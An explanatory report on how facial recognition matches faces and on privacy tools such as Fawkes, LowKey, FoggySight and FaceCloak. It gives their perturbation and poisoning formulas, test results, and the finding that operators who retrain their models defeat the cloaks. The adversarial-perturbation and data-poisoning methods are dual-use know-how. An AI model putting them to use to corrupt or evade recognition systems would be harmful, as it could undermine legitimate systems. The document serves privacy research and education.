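# Tools Citizens Use Against Facial Recognition, and How Long They Work

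## How does a facial recognition system identify someone, and where can that person interfere?

Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images of named people. Police forces use it to find suspects, border agencies to check travellers and shops to catch shoplifters. Since about 2010, researchers, artists and activists have been making tools to avoid it. Some tools alter a photo before its owner posts it, some change the look of a face with make-up or glasses, and some put patterns on clothing that cause camera software to overlook the wearer. Each tool works against a particular step in the recognition process. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the system, and the user is the person trying to avoid recognition.

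Facial recognition can identify people from photos they didn't know were public, as a New York prosecution shows. In spring 2024 the city's police wanted to name a young man whom surveillance cameras had filmed at a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University. The judge's decision, reproduced in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, describes how they identified him. Police ran a still from the video through their own software, found no match, and posted the still on Instagram. A fire marshal then ran the post through Clearview AI, whose software, according to Amsterdam News (2025), matches uploaded photos with billions of images from social media. The search led to pictures on the photo-sharing site SmugMug of a youth in cap and gown at his high school's 2022 graduation and in a tuxedo at the prom. About two hours after the marshal's first email, a detective had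 a name, a date of birth and a driver's licence number. The man, Zuhdi Ahmed, had "no idea" that the graduation pictures were public, he said in the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*. The judge dismissed the case in June 2025 on speedy-trial grounds.

### From photograph to list of numbers

An operator needs two kinds of picture. Reference images show people whose names the operator knows or can look up, and they usually come from websites or from government files such as passport photos. A query image shows the stranger the operator wants to name, and may come from a street camera, a police body camera or a bystander's phone. Reference images can include photos of a person that someone else posted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a report that the FBI had found a suspect in the January 2021 Capitol riot through his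 girlfriend's public Instagram page, where he appeared.

The software prepares every picture in the same way. Face detection first locates the face in the image, without identifying it. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists MTCNN and RetinaFace among the leading programs for this. An alignment step then locates a few points on the face and uses them to rotate, scale and crop it into a standard position. Finally, a neural network called the feature extractor turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, the embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) traces a typical system that reduces a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), and then to an embedding of 512 numbers.

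The system identifies a face by how close its list of 512 numbers is to other lists, since no single number can be read as a feature such as a nose or a jawline. Engineers train the extractor on millions of labelled face photos, rewarding it for placing photos of one person close together and photos of different people far apart. This takes so much data and computing power that many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished extractor, as Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition.

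The operator then uses the extractor to build a reference database, which stores one embedding for each known photo along with the person's identity. Storage hardly limits the database's size. In *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a city surveillance system, one 512-number embedding takes up about two kilobytes. Clearview had scraped more than three billion images by 2020. At one face per image, their embeddings would fill about six terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

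### The matching rule

When a query image arrives, the software computes its embedding q and compares it with each stored embedding r. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows from a common starting point and depends only on the angle between them:

S(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a database of people numbered i, each with a stored embedding rᵢ, and a threshold T that the operator sets, the rule is:

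result = the person i with the largest S(q, rᵢ), if that S(q, rᵢ) > T; otherwise "no match"

Some systems use the cosine distance, 1 − S, and accept the smallest distance below a threshold. The rule is the same.

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 512, and the operator had enrolled three people, Ana, Ben and Cara. A street camera photographs Ana, and the extractor turns the picture into (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding in this example is a vector of length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Ana's enrolled embedding is (1, 0), so the similarity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

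| Enrolled person | Reference embedding | Similarity to the query (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Cara | (−1, 0) | −0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software returns Ana's name because the embedding of her street picture is close enough to that of her stored one. The two differ because light, angle and age all shift an embedding. Da Hora objects to the technology because operators treat closeness between embeddings as though it were identity.

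Real systems apply the same rule with different thresholds. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35. The access-control software in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) labels a face "Unknown" unless its nearest neighbour has a straight-line distance below 1.0 and a cosine similarity above 0.4. The similarity test is redundant. For arrows of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2S, where S is the similarity, so a distance below 1.0 already requires a similarity above 0.5. Engineers tune the threshold separately for each extractor, and a value that is strict for one may be lax for another.

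### Verification, identification and their errors

Unlocking a phone with one's face is one-to-one verification. The software compares the new picture with the owner's stored embedding and accepts or rejects it. Police trying to name a stranger use one-to-many identification, which compares the picture with everyone in the database. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as identification with a database of one person. Most of the tools they survey target identification, which often happens without the consent of the person in the picture.

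Either task can fail in two ways. A missed match occurs when the software fails to return a person who is in the database, and a false match occurs when it returns somebody else. Both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. If the operator in the example raised it to 0.9, the software would not match Ana's street picture. If the operator lowered it to 0.5 and Ana were not in the database, the software would return Ben instead.

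The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. Biometric Update reported that an algorithm by the company Iris ID, placed near the middle of more than 350 entries in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), missed about 1.1% of true pairs in its best category at a setting that accepts one false pair in a million. That is accurate enough to unlock a phone, but applied to three billion stored faces, the same false match rate would produce about 3,000 wrong candidates per search. Error rates for one-to-many searches are therefore given per search rather than per pair of faces. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of the best algorithms in NIST's July 2024 results, made by NEC, missed 0.15% of enrolled people at a setting where one in a thousand searches for someone outside the database still returned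 a match.

Investigators often search without a threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold above zero, from investigation, which sets the threshold at zero. For investigation, the software returns a fixed number of best candidates, however weak they are, and a person picks among them. Ahmed's case looked much more like investigation. The Clearview search returned hundreds of results, and the judge found nothing in the emails to explain how the marshal had settled on one red-haired youth.

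Such choices are sometimes wrong. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) describes a public lewdness case in which the police department's facial identification section found no match. Hours later a different unit produced one, and police arrested Trevis Williams, who did not fit the victim's description. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

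### How a faint change can move an embedding

Most of the tools exploit a weakness of neural networks, which is that small changes to a photo's pixels can move its embedding a long way while the photo still looks much the same to a person. Anyone with a copy of a feature extractor can calculate which small change to each pixel would push the embedding furthest from its proper place, make those changes, and repeat the process. A change computed to make a model err, whether to an image or an object, is called an adversarial perturbation.

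*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) builds perturbations into decorative photo filters. For a photo x and an extractor f, it searches for an altered photo x̂ that brings the similarity between the two embeddings, S(f(x), f(x̂)), close to zero. The target is zero, where the embeddings are at a right angle, because pushing them further apart would alter the picture more and isn't needed to prevent a match.

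Users rarely have a copy of the operator's extractor, so the tool usually computes its perturbation on a known extractor, called a surrogate model, in the hope that the change will also fool the operator's. The degree to which it does so is called transfer. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested transfer by leaving one extractor out of their filters' training and then trying the filters against it.

There is some reason to expect that a perturbation designed on a surrogate model will also work on the operator's system. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared embeddings from different face models. Without any conversion, searching one model's database with another's embeddings put the right person first less than 1% of the time. Fitting a simple linear conversion between the models raised the share of true pairs accepted from about 1% to between 64% and 97%,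 depending on the photo collection, at a setting that admits 1% of false pairs. Separate models therefore arrange faces in much the same pattern, but along different axes. A perturbation may still fail to carry over, since it may exploit a quirk that only the surrogate has. Of the 30 tools that Wenger and colleagues tabulated, seven assumed full access to the operator's system, which they call often unrealistic, and only 12 had been tested against a real-world recognition system.

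### Five points of interference

Wenger and colleagues, who found no tool that gave lasting protection, divide the process into five stages at which a user can interfere.

| Stage | What the user tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image collection | Keep usable pictures out of the operator's hands | An artist in China used a map of street cameras to guide people past them with their faces turned away |
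| Preprocessing | Stop the software from finding the face, or strip the identity from it | Make-up that defeats face detection |
| Training the feature extractor | Spoil the photos from which the extractor learns | Noise that makes photos worthless as training data |
| Building the reference database | Attach a wrong embedding to the user's name | Fawkes, a program that alters photos before the user posts them |
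| Query matching | Change the query image so that its embedding misses the stored one | Glasses with a computed pattern on the frame |

A person cannot do all of this alone. Blocking mass copying of photos takes help from the websites that host them, and spoiling an extractor takes a great many people, because one person's pictures are a tiny part of the millions in its training data. An individual's main options are to hide from cameras and detectors, corrupt their own reference photos, or alter the query.

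In poisoning, the user corrupts pictures that the operator will collect for training or for the reference database, so that the system later gives wrong results on clean pictures. Evasion leaves the operator's stored data correct. The user instead alters the query image, or the face or body in front of the camera.

The three-person example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose Ana poisons her online photos before the operator collects them, and her stored embedding lands at (0.6, −0.8) instead of (1, 0). A clean street picture at (0.8, 0.6) now has a similarity of zero to it, so she ranks below Ben even on a list of candidates. But if one unaltered photo of her gets into the database, it restores the reference at (1, 0), and the system can match her again. Now suppose she leaves her photos unaltered and wears something that moves the street picture to (0.6, −0.8). Her similarity to her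 correct reference falls to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7, and the software reports no match. This works even if her old photos are online. However, she has to do it at every camera, and it fails against an investigator who doesn't use a threshold, because at 0.6 Ana is still at the top of the list.

In the five-stage scheme, Wenger and colleagues assume that the user has no special access to the system and controls only their own images, and that the operator works at scale and is not looking for this particular user. They expect that the tools "will likely fail" if the operator makes a targeted effort, such as hiring a private investigator.

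In Ahmed's case, the assumption holds for Clearview but not for the detectives. Clearview collected his school pictures along with billions of others and had no interest in him, which is the situation poisoning tools address. The detectives wanted one man and kept looking after their first search failed. Evasion against an operator like that has to work in every frame. The Intercept's *NYPD Used High-Tech Surveillance to Find Gaza Paint Splatter Protester, Docs Show* (2026) describes the hunt for a person in a mask and hat who had thrown red paint on a statue at Columbia in September 2024. Detectives used 21 camera angles and say they followed their suspect for more than two hours, through a change of clothes, until a street camera caught someone in similar clothing with the mask off. They ran that frame through facial recognition and got a name.

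## How do photo-cloaking tools work?

Cloaking is a form of poisoning in which users make faint adversarial changes to their photos before posting them. A cloak protects only the photos it is added to. Ahmed did not know that his school pictures were public, so whoever posted them would have had to cloak them.

### How Fawkes alters a photo

The best-known cloaking program is Fawkes, from the University of Chicago. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe its design. The program needs the user's photos, a feature extractor to serve as the surrogate model, and a public collection of photos of other people. It picks some of those people at random and averages each one's embeddings into a single point, the centroid. It then chooses as its target the person whose centroid lies furthest from the user's photos:

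T = the person k for whom min Dist(Φ(x), Cₖ) is largest, where the minimum runs over all the user's photos x

Φ is the feature extractor, Φ(x) is the embedding of photo x, Cₖ is the centroid of person k, and Dist is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Because of the minimum, the program measures each candidate's distance from the closest of the user's photos, so a target has to be far from all of them.

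The program then pairs each of the user's photos with a random photo of the target and solves a second problem:

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) by changing δ, subject to |δ| < ρ

Here x is the user's photo, x_T is the target's photo, δ is the cloak, and x ⊕ δ is the user's photo with the cloak added. |δ| measures how different the cloaked photo looks from the original, using DSSIM (structural dissimilarity), which is zero for identical pictures. ρ is the largest difference the user will accept, and Shan and colleagues mostly set it at 0.007. The program searches for the cloak that brings the photo's embedding as close as possible to the target's while keeping the photo nearly the same to a human eye.

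The program turns the limit into a penalty by minimising the distance plus λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0). The added term is zero while the change |δ| stays within the limit ρ and grows once the change exceeds it, and λ sets how heavily the excess counts. The program adjusts the pixels 1,000 times, each time in the direction that lowers the total.

Shan and colleagues push the embedding toward a target. Pushing it away from the user's real embedding in any direction would be simpler, but a target makes the search faster and keeps the embedding from reaching an extreme value that an operator could spot as an anomaly. Each photo also gets its own cloak, so an operator cannot find one pattern and subtract it from all of them.

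### Why the software then misses a clean photo

In the previous section's example, Ana's online photo has the embedding (1, 0). Suppose Fawkes considers two strangers with centroids at (0, −1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their distances from Ana's photo are 1.41 and 1.79, so the program targets the second stranger, who is farther away. It alters the photo to move its embedding towards (−0.6, −0.8) and reaches the limit on visible change at (0.6, −0.8). This is the poisoned embedding from the earlier example, and her clean street picture is still at (0.8, 0.6).

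| Enrolled person | Stored embedding | Similarity to Ana's street picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, before cloaking | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Ana, after cloaking | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Cara | (−1, 0) | −0.8 |

Ben now has the highest score. With a threshold of 0.7 the software reports no match, and with a threshold of 0.5 or none it returns Ben's name. The stranger who served as the target isn't in the database and doesn't need to be. The cloak works because it has moved Ana's stored embedding so far from her real face that another person's embedding is closer to it.

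Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes mainly for an operator who also trains a classifier. The operator adds a final layer to a finished extractor and trains that layer on the collected photos and names. The layer divides the space of embeddings into one region per enrolled person and gives each new picture the name of the region it falls in. If Ana's training photos are all cloaked, her region forms around (0.6, −0.8), and the area where her clean pictures fall becomes part of Ben's region. The protection therefore depends on other people being enrolled. When Shan and colleagues enrolled only two people, the protection rate, meaning the share of the user's clean test pictures that the system fails to match to them, was 68%. With more than six people, it was above 99%.

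### What the 2020 tests found

For their main tests, Shan and colleagues trained two neural network designs on each of two large photo collections, which gave them four extractors. They then acted as the operator and enrolled dozens to hundreds of public figures, with one person's photos cloaked. When the user's surrogate was the same as the operator's extractor, the protection rate was 100%.

A user will rarely have the same extractor as the operator, and an ordinary cloak made on one extractor barely moved the embedding on another. Fawkes therefore makes cloaks on extractors that have undergone adversarial training, which means they were trained on perturbed images so that small changes affect their output less. A cloak that still works on such an extractor has to exploit features that other extractors share. These cloaks protected the user in 95% to 100% of test pictures for every pairing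 of extractors, and in 100% when the operator trained a new extractor on a collection that included the cloaked photos. The claim that Fawkes gives "95+% protection" is based on these results.

The tests on commercial services were much smaller. The team collected 82 pictures of one co-author, uploaded 50 of them to each service as named photos, and used the other 32, uncloaked, as query images. Cloaks from an ordinary surrogate gave 100% protection on Microsoft's Azure Face, 34% on Amazon's Rekognition and none on Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from a hardened surrogate gave 100% on all three. This shows that the method can work on a commercial system, but one face and 32 pictures are weak evidence of how often it works for other people.

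The protection also depended on the operator having few uncloaked photos of the user. Once more than 15% of the user's collected photos were uncloaked, the protection rate fell below 39%. For most people who have used the internet for years, the uncloaked share of their online photos is far higher than 15%.

Ben Zhao, one of the designers of Fawkes, said in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition* that he expected "short term countermeasures" against it, but that such tools would matter in the long run. Newer recognition models have since defeated both Fawkes and its first rival, LowKey, so the figures for both apply to the systems of 2020 and 2021.

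### LowKey and the search for nearest neighbours

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) argued in *LowKey* that Fawkes was designed to defeat the wrong kind of system. High-performing systems use a large, already trained extractor to find the stored photos nearest to the query, as in the matching rule above, rather than training on each enrolled person. Police also often read a list of candidates, so a cloak that moves the right person from first place to second hasn't hidden them. In the example, Ana is still second of three after cloaking.

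LowKey therefore has no target person. It changes the photo so as to maximise

(average shift of the embedding across four surrogate models) − α · (visible difference from the original)

The visible difference is LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people, and α sets its weight. The four surrogates combine two network designs with two training methods, because a photo that fools all four is more likely to fool a fifth that the user has never seen. For each surrogate, the program counts the shift of both the altered photo and a blurred copy, because an operator could otherwise remove the perturbation by blurring the picture. The program also runs face detection and alignment inside the calculation, so that the perturbation survives the cropping and resizing that come before the extractor.

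Cherepanova and colleagues' test was much closer to a real search than the one for Fawkes. They used photos of 530 known people and, for the Amazon test, added a million photos of others to the database. They protected the stored photos of 100 people, then searched with unprotected pictures of them. They also ran Fawkes on the same photos at its highest setting.

| Search result | Unprotected photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
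|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: right person first | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon: right person in first 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure: right person first | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

With Fawkes, each service ranked the correct person first about 16 percentage points less often, but that person appeared among the top 50 matches almost as often as before. A year earlier, the designers of Fawkes had measured a 100% success rate on the same two services. The larger database, the use of a hundred faces instead of one, and any updates to the services could all have contributed to the difference. The makers of the rival tool ran the comparison, but they used the Fawkes team's own code.

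A separate experiment showed why LowKey uses several surrogates. A perturbation computed on one model cut that model's recognition rate to 0.4%, counting a search as successful if the right person was among the top 50 matches, but a different model still recognised 53% of the pictures. With all four surrogates, recognition was between 2.4% and 4.2% on four models not used to compute the perturbation. Those models were trained on the same photo collection as the surrogates, which probably made them easier to fool than an outside system would be.

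### How much must the photo change?

Both tools have a setting, called ρ in Fawkes, that strengthens protection by allowing more visible changes to the photo. When Shan and colleagues gave the operator a much more heavily hardened extractor than the user's, protection fell to 64%. They restored it to 100% by allowing a visible difference above 0.01. The downloadable Fawkes program offers this choice as three modes, low, mid and high, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

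A small increase in LowKey's α setting makes photos look better but greatly weakens the protection. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's first 50 results included the right person 17.2% of the time, up from 2.4%, and Azure's recognition rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

Large photos were harder to protect. The team tested this on ten people, with 20 query pictures each, and strengthened the perturbation by running the program for more steps.

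| LowKey steps on full-size photos | Amazon: right person first | Amazon: right person in first 50 | Azure: right person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

Even at the strongest setting, Amazon still listed the right person 32.5% of the time. The services shrink and align large photos in ways the user cannot see, which weakens the perturbation. Posting fewer photos helped, and the rate fell to 11% with five stored pictures of each person instead of an average of 17. Small query pictures, like those from a low-resolution security camera, lowered it from 32.5% to 19%.

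The marks these tools leave on photos are easy to see. Cherepanova and colleagues found that Fawkes left lines on the nose or shapes like a moustache, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. They suspected that fooling the best systems requires visible changes. Users therefore have to accept an odder-looking profile picture to get stronger protection.

### Decoys that protect someone else

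Neither tool does much for a person if the operator already has unaltered photos of them. FoggySight, a scheme from the University of Washington (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020), addresses this case by having volunteers alter their own photos to serve as decoys. Each decoy shows a volunteer's face, but its embedding lies near that of the person who needs protection, so a search for that person returns many volunteers.

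Suppose Ana's clean photo, with its embedding at (1, 0), is already in the database and has a similarity of 0.8 to her street picture. Ben alters one of his own photos so that its embedding lands at (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to Ana's street picture is 0.94, so the search returns Ben first. Cara also makes a decoy, but it lands at (0.96, −0.28), on the other side of Ana's photo from the street picture. Its similarity is only 0.6, so Ana's photo still ranks above it. Nobody knows where the next street picture will fall, so the scheme needs many decoys.

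Each volunteer solves a problem much like the one in Fawkes:

minimise D(f(x + δ), v) by changing δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the volunteer's photo, f is the extractor, v is the point the decoy should reach, D is the distance between embeddings, and ε is the maximum change to any pixel value. Evtimov and colleagues compared several choices of v, using 50 photos each of 19 people. The protected person still came first in 80% to 90% of searches when every volunteer aimed at the same photo of that person, but in about 20% when each volunteer aimed at a randomly chosen one. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings worked less well on short lists of results but took fewer decoys to have an effect.

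With access to the operator's extractor, volunteers needed two to four decoys for every clean photo. Against Azure, whose extractor they could not see, they needed 36 decoys per clean photo to bring identification below 10%, and each decoy needed more than twelve times the pixel change that had been enough when the extractor was known. At that ratio, someone with 50 clean photos in a database would need 1,800 decoys. Shan and colleagues had tried a similar idea with a single helper account. It kept protection above 87% as long as clean photos made up less than 31% of the total, but only when the user knew the operator's extractor.

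The volunteers also have to spread the work evenly. If one volunteer supplies most of a person's decoys, the search will keep returning that volunteer's name. Evtimov and colleagues think the scheme can create doubt about who is in a picture but is insufficient for anyone who must not be found.

### Images that a model cannot learn from

Some researchers have aimed at the training of the extractor itself. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes a picture useless as training data. A neural network learns by correcting its errors. For each training picture it makes a prediction, measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts itself to reduce it. If the loss is already close to zero, there is almost nothing to correct, and the picture contributes almost nothing. The method looks for noise that brings this about:

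minimise over θ the average of [ minimum over δ of L(f′(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f′ is the surrogate network, θ is its adjustable numbers, x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, δ is the noise and ε is the limit on the noise. The program alternates between training the network a little and adjusting the noise to reduce the loss further. Unlike most adversarial perturbations, this noise lowers the model's error. Huang and colleagues limited the noise to 8 of the 255 brightness steps for each pixel value.

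The effect is large when every training picture carries the noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, a network was 94.8% accurate after normal training but 19.9% accurate after training on altered pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

The method depends on altering the whole collection, because unaltered pictures still produce errors that the network learns from. One collection that researchers use to train face extractors holds over five million photos of 85,000 people, so one user's 20 altered pictures make no difference to it. A trained extractor also produces useful embeddings for people who weren't in its training data, so it can recognise the user once the operator enrols a photo of them. Only someone who controls a large share of the training data, such as a big photo-sharing site, could use the method to weaken an extractor.

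An operator can also break the noise's protection with adversarial training, which creates perturbed copies of each picture. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) shows that the protection fails because these copies have a high loss again, and proposes a stronger noise that keeps their loss low too. Early versions of the method also weakened when the operator converted the pictures to greyscale, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026).

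### FaceCloak makes one mask for all of a user's photos

Fawkes and LowKey run a long calculation for every photo. Newer tools calculate a single mask for each person, which the user can then add to any picture. Earlier versions of these tools needed many photos of the user to calculate the mask, but FaceCloak, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, needs only one. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, May 2026) describes FaceCloak's three stages.

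In the first stage, an image generator takes the embedding of the user's photo and produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different expressions, lighting, poses and backgrounds. In the second, the program calculates one mask that works on all eight. It finds the face nearest to the user and the face furthest away in a gallery of other people's photos, and then minimises

(1/n) Σ [ ‖φ(Sᵢ + δ) − φ(G⁻)‖ − ‖φ(Sᵢ + δ) − φ(G⁺)‖ ]

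In this formula, Sᵢ is one of the n synthetic pictures, δ is the mask, φ is the surrogate extractor, G⁻ is the furthest face and G⁺ is the nearest. The mask pulls the user's embedding towards a very different face and away from a lookalike. It may change most pixel values by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, and those around the eyes, nose and mouth or in areas of fine detail by up to 32. In one test, the higher limit around the facial features raised average protection from 76.6% to 85.8%, while two other refinements together added one point. In the third stage, the program adds the finished mask to any new photo of the user, which takes almost no computing.

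Yahn and colleagues tested the masks on three photo collections and ten recognition models. They used two of the collections, with 500 people each, to test identification among more than 10,000 photos of other people, and the third, with 1,000 people, to test one-to-one verification. They repeated the identification tests with three surrogates, so those results are ranges.

| Photo collection | Average protection, first result only | Average protection, first five results | Best earlier tool, first result only |
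|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Commons (identification) | 85.4–88.3% | 79.3–83.2% | 76.8–81.7% |
| Privacy-Celebrities (identification) | 80.9–81.1% | 75.3–75.8% | 64.5–67.8% |
| CelebA-HQ (verification) | 82.9% | not applicable | 79.3% |

On average, FaceCloak outperformed every earlier tool, though the figures for those tools come from earlier papers, not new runs. Protection also varied widely between facial recognition models. In the verification test, it was 97.5% against one model and 65.5% against another, and users have no way of knowing which kind an operator has.

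The test also runs in the opposite direction from a street search. Yahn and colleagues cloaked the query image and compared it with clean stored photos of the same person, whereas someone who cloaks their posts wants a clean query to miss cloaked stored photos. The similarity between any one cloaked photo and any one clean photo is the same either way, but the ranking against other people's photos can differ. A cloaked query has moved towards other people's faces, so one of them can easily outrank the user. With a clean query, a stranger has to resemble the user to come first. The protection rates therefore don't measure the chance of escaping a street camera. They better fit a case in which somebody takes a cloaked photo from the web and tries to identify the person in it.

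The mask is also more visible than the faint change in the Fawkes tests. On SSIM, a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FaceCloak's pictures averaged 0.81 in the verification test, while the Fawkes limit of 0.007 corresponds to about 0.99. When Yahn and colleagues held the similarity at 0.95, masks still gave close to 70% protection on models other than the surrogate. Because a reusable mask puts the same pattern on every photo, anyone who obtains one photo with and without the mask can subtract one version from the other, recover most of the pattern, and use it to clean the user's other photos.

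### Digital make-up and masks that come off

Other current designs change the photo visibly. Make-up transfer tools add cosmetics to the face in the photo, using colours chosen to move the embedding as well. Some let the user describe the desired look in words. Zhang and colleagues explain that platforms' noise filters are less likely to remove the change because it resembles ordinary make-up. In the verification test that Yahn and colleagues report, three of these tools, published from 2022 to 2024, averaged 29.5%, 61.2% and 75.6%, in order of publication. All of them alter only the photo, and make-up worn on a real face is a separate problem.

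Erasable masks address another problem with cloaks, which also spoil the picture for friends and family. These tools hide the identity in the posted version but let an authorised person restore the original. One design uses a cryptographic key for this. Zhang and colleagues point out that because the change is reversible, an operator can try to reverse it too, and that the user has to keep a key safe.

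According to the survey, which covers several dozen face-protection methods, there is little evidence that such tools work outside controlled benchmarks. Most researchers have tested them against an operator who makes little or no effort to remove the protection.

### What people can install

Fawkes is the easiest to get. It runs on Mac and Windows and was still available for download in early 2026, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, which also reports over 840,000 downloads by May 2022. The current version, 1.0, dates from April 2021. Cherepanova and colleagues released LowKey as a website in 2021, for people who would not install software. On a fast graphics card, they found that Fawkes took an average of 54 seconds per photo and LowKey took 32.

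FoggySight is a proposal without an app, and its designers say it needs more testing before anyone relies on it. The code for unlearnable images and for FaceCloak is public on GitHub, but using it takes some programming skill. FaceCloak also needs more computing power than a typical home computer has, so Yahn and colleagues expect the user to send a photo to a server that makes the mask. The user would have to trust whoever runs that server with an uncloaked photo of their face.

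## How long does a cloaked photo stay protected when recognition models change?

A cloaked photo must keep fooling recognition software for as long as an operator has a copy of it. Most of the tests described so far measured protection only against the software available at the time. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues examined what happens to photos already collected when the software improves. Fawkes and LowKey both failed their tests. They also argue that no later tool can repair the damage, because the user has to alter a photo before releasing it, while the operator can respond afterward.

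### The user has to move first

Earlier researchers tested cloaks in a single exchange. The user alters some photos, the operator builds a system from them, and the user wins if the system misidentifies a clean picture while the altered photos still look like the originals. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that people keep posting and operators keep collecting. Their version runs in rounds, each with three steps:

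1. The user alters new photos with whatever tool is available and posts them.
2. The operator copies them and adds them to the photos from all earlier rounds.
3. The operator picks any recognition method that exists by then, applies it to any part of the collection, and tries to name the person in a clean picture.

The user cannot change a photo after the operator has copied it, whereas the operator can process it again whenever a better model appears. Under nearest-neighbour matching, which returns the name attached to the closest stored photo, one readable photo is enough to identify someone. The user is therefore safe in round t only if

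the photos from round j fool the operator's model of round t, for every j from 1 to t

A stronger cloaking tool does not protect photos that were cloaked with earlier versions, and the operator can ignore newer photos and match against the old ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common description of cloaking as an arms race, in which each side can respond to the other's last move, because people cannot re-cloak photos stored on someone else's server.

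Carlini explains in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS* that, for any given model, someone can usually compute a perturbation that fools it. A cloak, however, has to be a single perturbation that fools all models, including those nobody has built yet.

The operator has two further advantages. First, faces change slowly. Software that has learned a face at 20 can still recognise it at 30, so old photos remain useful, though photos of small children presumably become outdated sooner. Second, the operator knows more than the user. A tool meant for ordinary people has to be public, so the operator can download it and study its output. The operator's own model is usually secret, and the user never finds out whether the cloak worked.

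### The 2021 test

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photos as posted online and kept the other 30% as query images. In each run, one celebrity played the user and had every posted photo cloaked at the tool's strongest setting, while the other 529 people's photos stayed clean. The operator's software matched each of the user's clean query images to the nearest stored photo. They repeated this with 20 users and averaged the protection rates. Even an uncloaked person has a protection rate of a few percent, because the software makes mistakes.

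They tested Fawkes 0.3 (the original release), Fawkes 1.0 (a major update) and LowKey. On the operator's side, they ordered seven feature extractors by the date when everything needed to build each one had become public. They then repeated the main tests on PubFig, a collection of over 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities, and got similar results.

### An operator who retrains on the tool's own output

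The first kind of operator that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied, which they call adaptive, acts against the tool directly. This operator runs the cloaking program on a public collection of labelled faces to get pairs of clean and cloaked photos, then trains the feature extractor further until it gives both versions of a face similar embeddings. The operator can do this without the program's code, as long as they can put photos in and get cloaked photos out.

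The team started from WebFace, the extractor that Fawkes 0.3 uses as its surrogate. Before retraining, it misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of pictures, depending on the tool, and unprotected people in 8%. The team then trained it on photos of 265 of the celebrities, with LowKey cloaks for 150 of them and Fawkes 1.0 cloaks for 50, and tested it on other people. Cloaking no longer gave an advantage, and *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts review of the study, puts the error after retraining at 5% to 8% for everyone, cloaked or not.

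Fawkes was designed for an operator who trains a final layer on the collected photos, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested that case too. The cloaks worked better there at first, with protection of at least 93%, but retraining defeated them in the same way.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had suggested something similar in 2020. He told The New York Times that his company could use cloaked images to make its system better at handling altered photos, as Hill (2020) reported in *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*. Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team replied, in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, that such training does not work against poisoning. The 2021 results contradict him. Ordinary adversarial training is difficult because the perturbation can change in response to the model, but the perturbation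 on a posted photo is fixed, so the operator only has to train the model to ignore one pattern of alteration.

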